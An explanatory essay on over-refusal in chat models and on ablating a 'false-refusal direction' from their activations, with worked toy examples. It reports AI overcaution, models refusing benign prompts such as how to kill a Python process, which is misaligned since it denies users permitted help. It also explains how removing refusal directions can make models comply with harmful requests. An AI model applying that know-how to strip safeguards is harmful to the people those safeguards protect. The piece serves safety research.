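# Ablating a False-Refusal Direction to Reduce Over-Refusal of Benign Prompts

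## False refusals and the idea of editing them out

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as "how do I kill someone?" Some models also refuse safe requests, such as "how do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. Refusing a safe request is a *false refusal*, also called over-refusal or exaggerated safety, while refusing a harmful one is a *true refusal*. The Python question is a *pseudo-harmful prompt*, a safe prompt whose wording resembles a harmful one.

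False refusals can look silly. For example, Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta released in 2023, refused to explain how to kill the lights in a room, on the grounds that it should not encourage violent activities. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and proposes a repair that needs no further training. The method finds a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with false refusals, removes the part it shares with the direction for true refusals, and deletes the rest from the model.

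### Why safety training produces false refusals

In safety training, developers usually pair ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals, then adjust the model until it gives those replies a high probability. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* that verbs such as "kill", "destroy" and "attack" appear in the training examples mostly alongside harmful aims and refusals. A model can therefore fit the examples well by linking the verb directly to refusal and giving little weight to the noun that would show whether the request is harmful, such as "process" in the Python question.

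They state this as background, not as their own finding, but experiments with single words support it. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took safe prompts that a model refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. Across eight recent open models, refusal fell by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing an unimportant word instead changed refusal by at most 2 points.

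Adding an alarming word can also increase refusals. The same researchers took 20 safe prompts that Qwen3.5-4B, one of the eight models, almost never refused, and added one alarming word to the end of each. Refusal rose by 37 points more than it did with a neutral word. In nearly all of those refusals, however, the reply treated the added word as part of what the user wanted, so the model had misread the request, which is slightly different from reacting to the word alone. In the least affected model, using the synonym reduced refusal by only 3 points, so a single word cannot be the entire cause.

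How the model combines words may explain some of the rest. Attention is how these models carry information from one position in a text to another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured the attention from the last position of the prompt, just before the reply begins, to the nouns. In Qwen2.5-7B, nouns in pseudo-harmful prompts received less attention across most layers than nouns in plainly safe or plainly harmful prompts. This fits the idea that "kill" outweighs "process". But strengthening the attention to nouns did not cure the false refusals, so the lower attention looks more like a symptom than the cause.

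### How common false refusals are now

The newest commercial models seldom refuse harmless requests on their developers' own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports tests with safe requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them when testers queried it directly and 0.34% in the claude.ai app, where a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) adds safety guidance. Claude Opus 5 refused 0.09% directly and 0.47% in the app, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% and 1.54%, respectively. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes that model as less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests.

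Smaller open models do somewhat worse but still well. In *ACTR*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (September 2026) tested two of them on XSTest, a public test set that matches alarmingly worded safe prompts with harmful ones. Qwen3-8B refused 4.4% of the safe prompts and Gemma4-12B-it refused 4.8%.

Wang and colleagues developed their ablation method on models from 2023 and 2024, which refused safe prompts far more often. They measured the compliance rate, the share of prompts that a model answers instead of refusing, on OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult set of pseudo-harmful prompts. Gemma 7B answered 60.9% of them and Llama 3 8B answered 27.3%. The Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters answered 14.8%, 5.5% and 4.7%, respectively.

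The 95% and 4% figures come from different tests, so the difference between them does not measure progress, and refusal rates depend heavily on the test. Llama 3 8B refused nearly three quarters of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts but only 13.6% of a set of 66 XSTest prompts that Wang and colleagues had picked for being difficult. A 2024 model could therefore already score fairly well on XSTest, and a good XSTest score in 2026 does not rule out many false refusals on harder prompts. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita took the refused prompts for their synonym experiment from OR-Bench-Hard, and all eight of the recent models they tested had refused some.

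Further safety training can also easily raise these low rates. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained their two models further, using only prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. In one version, they updated a random selection of each model's internal units. Refusal of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 4.4% to 52% in Qwen3-8B and from 4.8% to 46.8% in Gemma4-12B-it, while Gemma's refusal of harmful prompts rose only from 82% to 83%. When they instead updated only units selected for their role in safety reasoning, refusal of safe prompts ended at 6.4% in Qwen and 4.8% in Gemma, and refusal of harmful prompts reached about 89% in both. A large increase in false refusals is therefore a common but avoidable side effect of making a model more cautious.

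System prompts show the same tension on a smaller scale. When Wang and colleagues added Meta's default safety prompt for Llama 2 to Llama 3 8B, the model's compliance with OR-Bench-Hard fell from 27.3% to 0.7%, while its compliance with harmful requests fell only from 3.1% to 1.5%. The tradeoff seems much better for Claude Fable 5.1. The claude.ai system prompt raised its share of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%, while producing the 0.34% of false refusals already mentioned. Anthropic's safe prompts are probably easier than those in OR-Bench-Hard, which would bias the comparison in Claude's favor.

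Averages also hide differences between subjects. On cyber-related tests of its coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused more malicious requests than the earlier Sonnet 4.6, but also more legitimate ones. Some mistaken blocks come from classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for danger, rather than from the chat model. Anthropic ran the tests in its system card without the extra safeguards it uses in production. One newer classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Anthropic's biology safeguards often switched users to a less capable model, until an update reduced these switches by about 85%, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Editing a chat model's activations does not change a separate classifier. The edit is relevant where the model itself refuses and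 someone has access to its internals, which for most researchers means open models.

### Directions inside a model

A chat model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer reads this list and adds its own result to it. The list is called the *residual stream*, and its contents at a given layer and token position are an *activation*. The activation at the end of a prompt holds much of what the model will use to choose the first word of its reply.

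Each activation is a vector, a list of numbers that gives a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *direction* is also a vector in that space. If a direction matches a feature, how far an activation extends along it measures how strongly that feature is present.

The usual way to look for one is the *difference-in-means*. Researchers run two sets of prompts through the model, say harmful ones and ordinary harmless ones, and record the activations at the same layer and token position. They average each set and subtract one average from the other:

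r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

Averaging removes most of the variation between prompts within a set, such as whether a harmless question is about cooking or tax. Subtracting one average from the other then leaves the consistent differences between the two sets. These should include a tendency to refuse, but also any other consistent differences, such as topic or tone, and subtraction alone can't separate them.

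As a toy example in two dimensions, suppose the harmful prompts average (4, 5) and the harmless ones (1, 1). Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing r by its length gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction but length one.

To find how far an activation x extends along r̂, one takes the dot product r̂·x: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. For x = (5, 5) this gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The *projection* of x onto the direction is the vector of that length pointing along r̂, here 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6). *Ablation* subtracts the projection from the activation:

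x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

In the example, x′ = (5, 5) − (4.2, 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6). The new activation has no component along r̂, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0, and the part of x at right angles to r̂ is unchanged. The operation is attractive because it removes only one dimension out of several thousand. To take refusal out of a model, researchers apply it at every layer and every token position, so that if a later layer writes the component back into the residual stream, it is removed again.

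Ablation treats all prompts the same way. In the toy example, the average harmful activation has a component of 6.4 along r̂, and the average harmless activation has a component of 1.4. Ablation sets both components to zero, so the model can no longer use this direction to distinguish the two sets.

In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted activations from Llama 2 7B Chat and found that pseudo-harmful prompts lay between the cluster of safe prompts and the cluster of harmful ones. For prompts the model had falsely refused, they subtracted a difference-in-means refusal vector from the activations, increasing the fraction from a tenth to the full vector until the model answered. Prompts whose activations extended further along the refusal direction generally needed more subtraction, with a moderate correlation of 0.63.

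Dabas and colleagues suggest a simplified account in which a model refuses whenever an activation extends past some threshold along the refusal direction. A false refusal is then a safe prompt whose activation exceeds that threshold. They offer this as an aid to intuition and do not claim to have proved it. If harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts both exceed the threshold along the same direction, removing that direction brings both below it, and the model answers the question about killing someone as well as the question about Python.

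In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already studied refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a direction whose removal stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and whose addition made it refuse harmless ones. They treated refusal as a single behaviour, without separating true refusals from false ones. Wang and colleagues aimed to remove the false refusals and keep the true ones.

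## Choosing the prompts and extracting the direction

Wang and colleagues find the false-refusal direction by adapting the procedure that Arditi and colleagues used for refusal in general. They calculate a difference-in-means at many places in the model to get candidate directions, then choose one using a separate group of prompts. The procedure needs a few hundred prompts and no training. Choosing a direction took Arditi and colleagues about an hour for their largest models.

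Researchers still use much the same method. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) extracts a refusal direction with nearly the same prompt collections, the same number of prompts and a similar selection test.

### The three sets of prompts

The harmful prompts come from AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC 2023, three public collections of requests that a model should refuse. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as "Describe two benefits of going to college". The pseudo-harmful prompts come from OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult part of a collection of about 80,000 safe prompts that language models wrote to seem toxic. Wang and colleagues use 128 prompts of each kind to compute the averages and set aside another 32 harmful and 32 pseudo-harmful prompts to choose among the candidates.

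The method keeps a harmful or pseudo-harmful prompt only if the model is likely to refuse it, because prompts that the model answers weaken the refusal component of the extracted direction. Suppose an activation has just two features, refusal and alarming wording. Compared with the average harmless prompt, a pseudo-harmful prompt that the model refuses is 4 units higher on refusal and 2 units higher on alarming wording. One that it answers is 2 units higher on alarming wording but no higher on refusal. If the model refuses every pseudo-harmful prompt in the set, the difference-in-means is (4, 2). If it answers half of them, the difference is (2, 2), and the direction reflects alarming wording as much as refusal.

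Wang and colleagues chose OR-Bench-Hard because it was the hardest set for the models. In preliminary experiments they also tried XSTest and OKTest, a set of 350 safe questions. They report that harder sets gave directions with more control over refusal, and that the direction from OR-Bench-Hard did the least damage to true refusals after they removed its overlap with the true-refusal direction. They give no figures for this comparison.

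A hard set also supplies enough refusals for the procedure, which needs 160 refused pseudo-harmful prompts, 128 for the average and 32 for the selection. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 7B refused 41% of OKTest, which would be about 144 questions if the rate held for the whole set, fewer than needed. The shortage is worse for recent models. Qwen3-8B refused 4.4% of safe prompts on XSTest. If that rate held for other safe prompts, researchers would need to try about 3,600 to collect 160 refusals.

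However, the safety of the hardest safe prompts is also the most open to dispute. Dabas and colleagues point out that OR-Bench-Hard labels a request for illicit trading techniques as safe, while other people might want a model to refuse it. Filtering for refused prompts probably makes this problem worse, since a model is more likely to refuse a borderline request than a clearly innocent one. The average may therefore include some "false" refusals that many people would want to keep.

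### The refusal score

The most accurate way to tell whether a model refuses a prompt is to generate the whole reply and read it. This is slow when many candidate directions must each be tested on dozens of prompts, so Arditi and colleagues devised a shortcut that uses only the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply.

The shortcut works because each model tends to begin its refusals in a few standard ways, such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". For each family of models, Arditi and colleagues listed the tokens that most often start a refusal. For the Llama and Gemma models the list contained a single token, "I". If P is the total probability that the model gives to the tokens on its list, then

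refusal score = log(P) − log(1 − P)

This score is the log-odds that the reply starts with a refusal token. It is positive when P is above one half, and the filter described above keeps prompts with a positive score.

Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.7 and "Sorry" a probability of 0.1, and both are on the list. Then P = 0.8, and the refusal score, using natural logarithms, is log(0.8) − log(0.2) = 1.39. If ablating a candidate direction reduces P to 0.2, the score becomes −1.39, a drop of 2.77. A candidate that only reduces P to 0.5 gives a score of 0, a drop of 1.39.

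Logarithms help when the model is nearly certain to refuse. Refusal probabilities of 0.98 and 0.998 look almost the same, but their scores are 3.89 and 6.21. The score can therefore show that a candidate has weakened a very firm refusal, even if the model would still refuse.

The first token can mislead, though. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an edited Llama 2 7B responds to "How can I steal someone's heart?" by explaining that a heart is a physical organ and that taking one is neither ethical nor legal. This is effectively a false refusal, but the score would probably treat it as an answer because it begins with "It". The reverse can also happen. When asked how to cut the heads off some fish, the same model at another setting begins "I'm happy to help", and the first token, "I", counts toward refusal. The score also misses replies that start willingly but decline a few sentences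 later.

The score decides both which prompts enter the averages and which candidate is selected, so these errors affect both steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest using the probability of a longer sequence of tokens instead. The score is probably good enough to rank candidates for the models they tested, since those models mostly refuse in stock phrases. A newer model that declines in more varied ways would need a new list of refusal tokens and a check that the score still works.

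### Where to measure the activations

Before a chat model reads a prompt, software wraps the user's text in a template, a fixed series of tokens that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The *post-instruction tokens* are those between the end of the user's text and the start of the reply. Llama 3 has five, of which the first ends the user's turn and the other four open the assistant's turn.

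Wang and colleagues record activations at each of these tokens in every layer. At each combination of layer and position, they calculate

w = (average activation on pseudo-harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so this gives 32 × 5 = 160 candidates for the false-refusal direction. Replacing the pseudo-harmful prompts with harmful ones gives 160 candidates for the true-refusal direction, *v*.

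Measuring at the post-instruction tokens is useful because the model has processed the entire request and is about to begin the reply. These tokens are also identical for every prompt, so the averages do not mix activations at different words, such as "process" and "college".

Experiments also support this choice. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the last token of the user's text with activations at the last token of the template. It used one cluster of harmful prompts that the model refused and another of harmless prompts that it answered, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. Harmless prompts that the model had refused were closer to the harmless cluster at the last token of the user's text, but closer to the refused cluster at the last token of the template. The first position therefore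 seems to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it.

To test this further, Zhao and colleagues took harmless prompts and appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. When they added the harmfulness direction, taken from the end of the user's text, the model tended to change its answer from no to yes. When they added the refusal direction, it generally still answered no. Later work has adopted the distinction. For instance, *HARC* (2026) takes its harmfulness direction from the end of the user's text and its refusal direction from the template.

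For repairing false refusals, it is more useful to extract the direction from the template than from the end of the user's text. The model often still represents the request as harmless at the end of the user's text, so a direction from there might capture little of the mistake. However, false and true refusals look more alike in the template, so *w* and *v* are likely to overlap there.

### Choosing one candidate

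Wang and colleagues first orthogonalize each candidate *w* against the corresponding *v*, which means subtracting the part of *w* that lies along *v*. They then discard candidates that disturb the model too much and pick the most effective of the rest.

They measure disturbance with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which compares two probability distributions. If p(t) is the probability of token t before the edit and q(t) is its probability afterwards, then

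KL = sum over all tokens of p(t) × log(p(t)/q(t))

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model can start its reply with only three tokens, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If ablating one candidate changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.04. If ablating another changes them to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.28. Wang and colleagues discard any candidate with a divergence above 0.2, so they would keep only the first.

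Arditi and colleagues average the divergence over harmless prompts in their version of this test. This makes sense because a successful edit has to change the first token on falsely refused prompts but should not affect ordinary ones. Their limit was 0.1, half of what Wang and colleagues allow.

Arditi and colleagues had two other rules. A direction had to cause refusals when they added it to activations on harmless prompts, and it could not come from the last fifth of the layers. Directions in the final layers can be close to the ones that produce particular words, so ablating one might only stop the model from saying "I", which would lower the refusal score without affecting the decision to refuse. Wang and colleagues describe only the KL limit. Because it limits first-token changes on harmless prompts, it gives some protection against this problem, but not much if the model rarely begins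 harmless replies with "I".

Finally, Wang and colleagues ablate each remaining candidate and measure the average refusal score on the 32 pseudo-harmful prompts set aside earlier. The candidate whose ablation lowers the score most becomes the false-refusal direction. They choose the true-refusal direction in the same way, using harmful prompts.

Before orthogonalization, the candidates that scored best for false refusal came from similar layers and positions to those that scored best for true refusal, which is another sign that the two directions are hard to separate. Ablating the false-refusal candidates generally lowered the refusal score less than ablating the true-refusal ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to pseudo-harmful prompts being less likely to cause refusal in the first place.

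### Alarming wording mixed with refusal

The filter ensures that the pseudo-harmful prompts in the average are mostly ones the model refuses, but they can still differ from the harmless prompts in other ways. In the two-feature example, the difference was (4, 2) even when the model refused every pseudo-harmful prompt, so the direction still included 2 units of alarming wording. Real prompts from OR-Bench-Hard and Alpaca could also differ in length, style and subject.

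Wang and colleagues do not explain why they use ordinary harmless prompts as the contrast. They follow Arditi and colleagues' formula and replace only the harmful set. Ordinary prompts are practical because they are easy to find and chat models nearly always answer them. They also give *w* and *v* the same baseline, which makes the two directions easier to compare. Harmful prompts also tend to use alarming words, so *v* should include some of the same differences in wording as *w*, and orthogonalization should remove part of them from *w*.

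Comparing pseudo-harmful prompts that the model refuses with those it answers would give a cleaner contrast. In the example, the difference is (4, 2) − (0, 2) = (4, 0), which is refusal alone. *ALTSTEER* (2026) applies this idea to harmful requests, subtracting the average for those a model answered from the average for those it refused, to reduce the influence of harmful content.

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) use a similar contrast for false refusals in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B legitimate tasks, such as translating a sentence or judging its sentiment, with text that was sometimes alarming. Within a single task, refused and answered prompts had fairly similar average activations. When Maskey et al. pooled the tasks, the averages were much further apart, which they attribute to mixing different kinds of task. A large difference between averages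 can therefore exaggerate how distinct refusal is. However, some of the answered prompts contained ordinary text from Alpaca, so the comparison controls for the task better than for alarming wording.

Maskey and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish false refusals from true ones using the model's activations. It was highly accurate from the first layer, before the model had done much processing. They suspect that it was partly detecting differences in the source texts. A direction that separates OR-Bench-Hard from Alpaca could similarly capture some differences in the texts rather than in refusal.

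The cleaner contrast has problems too. A model probably refuses the more alarming prompts and answers the milder ones, so some difference in wording would remain. The contrast also requires enough prompts of both kinds. Llama 2 13B answered only 5.5% of OR-Bench-Hard, or roughly 70 prompts if that rate held across the full set of about 1,200, while recent models refuse too few. Wang and colleagues report no test of this contrast, so it is unclear how much it would improve their direction.

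### How much the direction depends on the prompts

Dabas and colleagues object that methods of this kind estimate a direction from one set of prompts, and that even a modest change to the set can produce a substantially different direction. They tested this on Llama 2 7B, which before any edit answered an average of 61.5% of the safe prompts in five test sets. Wang and colleagues' method raised this to 86.4% when the direction came from OR-Bench prompts, but only to 63.9% when it came from OKTest prompts.

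This is a serious weakness, although the evidence is limited to one substitution in one model. Dabas and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, a form of fine-tuning called ACTOR. And OKTest may be an especially poor source, since Llama 2 7B probably refuses too few of its questions to supply the number of prompts the procedure requires. The OKTest direction may have come from fewer prompts than usual, or from a set that included prompts the model would have answered. Either would make the direction worse for reasons unrelated to the change in subject matter.

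The result also agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that harder prompts gave a better direction. Both groups found that the choice of prompts matters, but they disagree more about whether to choose the prompts carefully or abandon the method.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured how stable these directions are. They used the usual contrast between harmful prompts that a model refuses and safe prompts that it answers. They calculated a reference direction for Gemma 2 9B from about 20,000 prompts, then repeatedly recalculated it from random samples of 32 prompts of each kind. The new directions had an average *cosine similarity* of 0.96 to the reference, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. So 128 prompts per set should be more than enough for true refusals.

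The direction for false refusals was less stable than the one for true refusals. Joad and colleagues calculated each direction from separate samples of the same data. The true-refusal directions had an average similarity of 0.92, while directions contrasting refused safe prompts with answered safe prompts had a similarity of 0.77.

Changing the source had a much larger effect. True-refusal directions from the main collection had an average similarity of 0.70 to one from XSTest, compared with only 0.15 for false-refusal directions. The XSTest false-refusal direction used just 23 refused safe prompts, so some of this drop is probably noise. Noise is unlikely to explain most of it, though, because small samples reproduced the true-refusal direction well.

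Two directions can have low similarity and still have similar effects. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compares directions extracted from the same examples with different prompt formats. Their similarities ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but adding them to a model's activations changed its behavior by similar amounts. Joad and colleagues also found that adding very different refusal directions had nearly the same effect, but the results of ablating them depended heavily on which prompts they came from. Wang and colleagues' method relies on ablation, so the choice of prompts is likely to matter for it.

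Wang and colleagues suggest that more diverse pseudo-harmful prompts would give a better direction. This should help if different sources share most of their false-refusal direction, but it may not help much if they share little. Suppose several sources have directions of equal length, and each pair has a similarity of 0.15. Ablating one source's direction removes only about 2% of the component along another's. Ablating the average of two sources' directions removes about 58% of the component along each, but ablating the average of ten removes only about 24%. In this case, a broader set of prompts would affect more kinds of false refusal but reduce each less.

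## Removing the overlap with justified refusals

Ablating the unmodified *w* removes many true refusals along with the false ones. When Wang and colleagues ablated it in Llama 2 7B Chat, compliance with the benign prompts in OR-Bench-Hard rose from 14.8% to 100%, but compliance with harmful prompts rose from 2.3% to 46.1%.

They therefore subtract the part of *w* that lies along the true-refusal direction *v* and ablate only the remainder, *w*′. With this correction, the model complied with 65.6% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts and 3.1% of harmful prompts. The corrected edit kept about 60% of the improvement on safe prompts and caused almost none of the increase in compliance with harmful ones. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 128 prompts, in which case the rise from 2.3% to 3.1% is one extra harmful prompt.

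Subtraction may not account for the whole difference. Wang and colleagues choose among the candidates after correcting them, so *w* and *w*′ could come from different layers.

### Subtracting the overlap

Let v̂ be *v* divided by its length. The dot product v̂·w measures how far *w* extends along *v*, so the corrected direction is

w′ = w − v̂(v̂·w)

This is the ablation formula again, applied to a direction instead of an activation. The result is at right angles, or *orthogonal*, to *v*, which gives orthogonalization its name. Since v̂·v̂ = 1,

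v̂·w′ = v̂·w − (v̂·v̂)(v̂·w) = 0

Now suppose that we ablate *w*′ from an activation x. If ŵ′ is *w*′ divided by its length, the new activation x′ has this component along *v*:

v̂·x′ = v̂·x − (v̂·ŵ′)(ŵ′·x) = v̂·x

The subtracted term is zero because *v* and *w*′ are orthogonal, so ablating *w*′ leaves the component along *v* unchanged for any activation. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) give the same identity in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, then test how well it holds in a real model.

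The algebra also shows why ablating the uncorrected direction does harm. Ablating *w* instead of *w*′ reduces the component of an activation *x* along *v* by (v̂·ŵ)(ŵ·x). The first factor is the cosine similarity of the two directions, and the second is the component of *x* along *w*. If the directions overlap heavily, activations on harmful prompts also have a large component along *w*, so the edit removes much of the component along *v* that makes the model refuse those prompts.

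Wang and colleagues can also subtract only a fraction λ of the overlap, which gives a direction between *w* and *w*′.

### An example in two dimensions

In a toy example, v = (1, 0), w = (0.6, 0.8), and the model refuses a prompt when its two coordinates sum to more than 3. A harmful prompt at (5, 1) has a sum of 6 and a pseudo-harmful prompt at (2, 3) has a sum of 5, so the model refuses both. It answers an ordinary harmless prompt at (0.5, 1), where the sum is 1.5.

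These positions match the two directions. The harmful prompt differs from the harmless prompt by (4.5, 0), which points along *v*, and the pseudo-harmful prompt differs from the harmless prompt by (1.5, 2), which points along *w*.

The dot product of the harmful prompt with *w* is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8, so ablating *w* subtracts 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.28, 3.04). This leaves (2.72, −2.04), which sums to 0.68, and the model therefore now answers.

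Since v̂·w = 0.6, the corrected direction is w′ = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.8). Ablating w′ sets the second coordinate to zero and leaves the first unchanged.

| Prompt | Before the edit | After ablating *w* | After ablating *w*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0.5, 1): answers | (−0.16, 0.12): answers | (0.5, 0): answers |
| Pseudo-harmful | (2, 3): refuses | (−0.16, 0.12): answers | (2, 0): answers |
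| Harmful | (5, 1): refuses | (2.72, −2.04): answers | (5, 0): refuses |

The edit would not fix every false refusal. A pseudo-harmful prompt at (4, 2) moves to (4, 0), and the model still refuses it because the first coordinate alone is enough to cause a refusal. The edit leaves that coordinate unchanged for safe prompts as well as harmful ones, which is a plausible reason why *w*′ fixed fewer false refusals in Llama 2 than *w* did.

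A harmful prompt at (2.5, 2) shows the opposite problem. The model refuses it before the edit, when the sum is 4.5, but answers it after the edit moves it to (2.5, 0). Its component along *v* is unchanged, but the refusal depended partly on the other coordinate, which the proof does not cover. The model might also start answering harmful requests that are mildly worded or whose aim is only partly apparent.

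### What the remaining direction measures

In the toy example, the harmless and harmful prompts have the same second coordinate, 1, while the pseudo-harmful prompt has 3. The averages in the real procedure follow a similar pattern. The harmful and harmless averages have the same component along *w*′, because *w*′ is orthogonal to *v*, the harmful average minus the harmless average. The pseudo-harmful average's component is larger by exactly the length of *w*′.

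So *w*′ captures what distinguishes the pseudo-harmful prompts from both other sets. Ablating it removes no more from the average harmful prompt's activation than from the average harmless one's, at least at the layer and position where Wang and colleagues extracted it. Since the KL limit is meant to keep ordinary replies nearly unchanged, there is some reason to expect little effect on true refusals too. This isn't guaranteed, because individual harmful prompts can lie far from their average and the model might be more sensitive to the ablation on harmful prompts.

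A quirk of OR-Bench-Hard, such as the style of its prompts, may partly distinguish the pseudo-harmful prompts. Orthogonalization cannot remove a quirk that the harmful prompts lack. The selection step gives some protection, because ablating a purely stylistic direction should not lower the refusal score much.

Orthogonalization also increases the effect of sampling error when *w* and *v* are nearly parallel. If *w* has length 10 and its cosine similarity to *v* is 0.6, as in the toy example, *w*′ has length 8. If the similarity is 0.95, *w*′ has length only 3.1. An error of length 1 at right angles to *v* is then 10% of the length of *w* but 32% of the length of *w*′, enough to turn *w*′ by up to about 18 degrees. The directions are probably not that close in most models. Maskey and colleagues compared comparable directions in Llama 3.1 8B and found a cosine similarity of about 0.41.

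### Using one direction at every layer

Wang and colleagues orthogonalize each candidate against the *v* from the same layer and token position, but ablate the chosen *w*′ at every layer and position. The proof holds wherever *v* has the same direction as at the original layer and position, but that direction may change from layer to layer.

Suppose the true-refusal direction at another layer of the toy model is (0.8, 0.6). The harmful prompt at (5, 1) has a component of 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 along it. The edit moves the prompt to (5, 0), which reduces the component to 4.0. This weakens true refusal at that layer by 13%, even though *w*′ is orthogonal to the original *v*.

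Directions for some other traits change a lot with depth. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) examines risk-taking directions in models with 28 to 34 layers. Most of these directions changed so much that their versions from distant layers were nearly orthogonal. The most stable direction kept a similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 between layers that were 14 to 16 layers apart.

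The evidence is mixed on whether refusal directions are similar across layers. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) found that refusal directions calculated at many points in Qwen2.5-7B were very similar across the layers where refusal is strong. If the same is true of Llama 3 8B, a *w*′ orthogonal to *v* at one of these layers will be nearly orthogonal to *v* at the others. But the LessWrong post *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms* found that in the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, refusal directions were mostly similar only between nearby layers.

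*v* can change between layers without moving closer to *w*′. Llama 3 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so if *v* turned at random, it would stay almost orthogonal to *w*′. The two would overlap more if *v* turned toward something that *w*′ also contains. This might be alarming wording, which could contribute to *v* by different amounts at different layers.

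The procedure already calculates *v* at every layer, so researchers could easily measure the similarity between the chosen *w*′ and each *v*. If some similarities are large, they could use a separate *w*′ for each layer, orthogonal to that layer's *v*. This would extend the proof to every layer at the chosen token position, but it might prevent fewer false refusals because many layers would no longer use the candidate that scored best.

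### The best candidates move to later layers

The mismatch between layers matters more because orthogonalization changes which candidate performs best. In Llama 3 8B, the best true-refusal candidates are near layer 13. The best false-refusal candidates are close to them when λ is 0, but shift to about layer 24 as λ rises to 0.6.

The shift probably occurs because candidates near layer 13 reduce false refusals mainly through the part they share with *v*. Once Wang and colleagues subtract most of that part, what remains affects refusal less than the remainder at layer 24 does. The shift is therefore evidence that orthogonalization does more than slightly adjust the same direction.

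Maskey and colleagues also found signs that later layers matter for false refusals. In Llama 3.1 8B, they took a prompt that the model had falsely refused and replaced the output of one attention head (one of the parallel parts of a layer's attention) with its output on a prompt that the model had answered. The five most effective heads were all in layers 25 to 30. This is weak evidence by itself, because even the best head changed the outcome for only 3 of 49 false refusals. Steering the activations at layer 30 alone had a much larger effect, reducing the false refusal rate from 55% to about 18%.

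Another result seems to suggest the opposite. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted activations from Llama 2 7B Chat at the last token of each prompt. Harmful and pseudo-harmful prompts formed visibly different groups at layer 13 but overlapped more and more in deeper layers, so one might expect the middle layers to provide the best direction for separating false refusals from true ones.

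Both findings can be right. A direction can distinguish two kinds of prompt well without affecting the reply. At layer 13, the visible difference may mostly reflect what the user is asking for. In later layers, the model is about to refuse both kinds of prompt, so their activations may look alike even though a small difference still influences the decision. The plots could hide this difference because they show only the two dimensions in which the activations vary most. Llama 2 may also behave differently from Llama 3.

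If the false-refusal direction comes from layer 24, the method makes it orthogonal to *v* at that layer, but the *v* that best controls true refusal comes from around layer 13. The edit also applies at layer 13, so it could remove part of the layer-13 *v* if *v* changes much between the two layers.

Layer 24 is also just short of the final fifth of the layers, which Arditi and colleagues excluded and which starts at about layer 25 in a 32-layer model. A candidate from layer 24 might therefore still lower the refusal score partly by making the word "I" less likely. Reading complete replies for the top few candidates would show whether this had happened.

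### Effects that pass through later layers

Even if *v* were the same at every layer, the proof would apply only to the activation immediately after the edit. The next layer takes the whole activation as input, so removing the component along *w*′ can change how much that layer adds along *v*.

For example, suppose a later layer in the toy model adds 2 units along *v* whenever the second coordinate is above 0.5. Without an edit, the layer moves the harmful prompt from (5, 1) to (7, 1). After ablation, the prompt enters the layer at (5, 0), so the layer adds nothing. The component along *v* ends at 5 instead of 7, although the ablation did not change it directly.

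Wollschläger and colleagues observed an effect of this kind. They used optimization to find a direction that affected refusal and was orthogonal to the usual difference-in-means direction. On 128 harmful prompts, they ablated one direction at a time and measured how strongly the other appeared in the activations at each layer. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers, even though the two were orthogonal.

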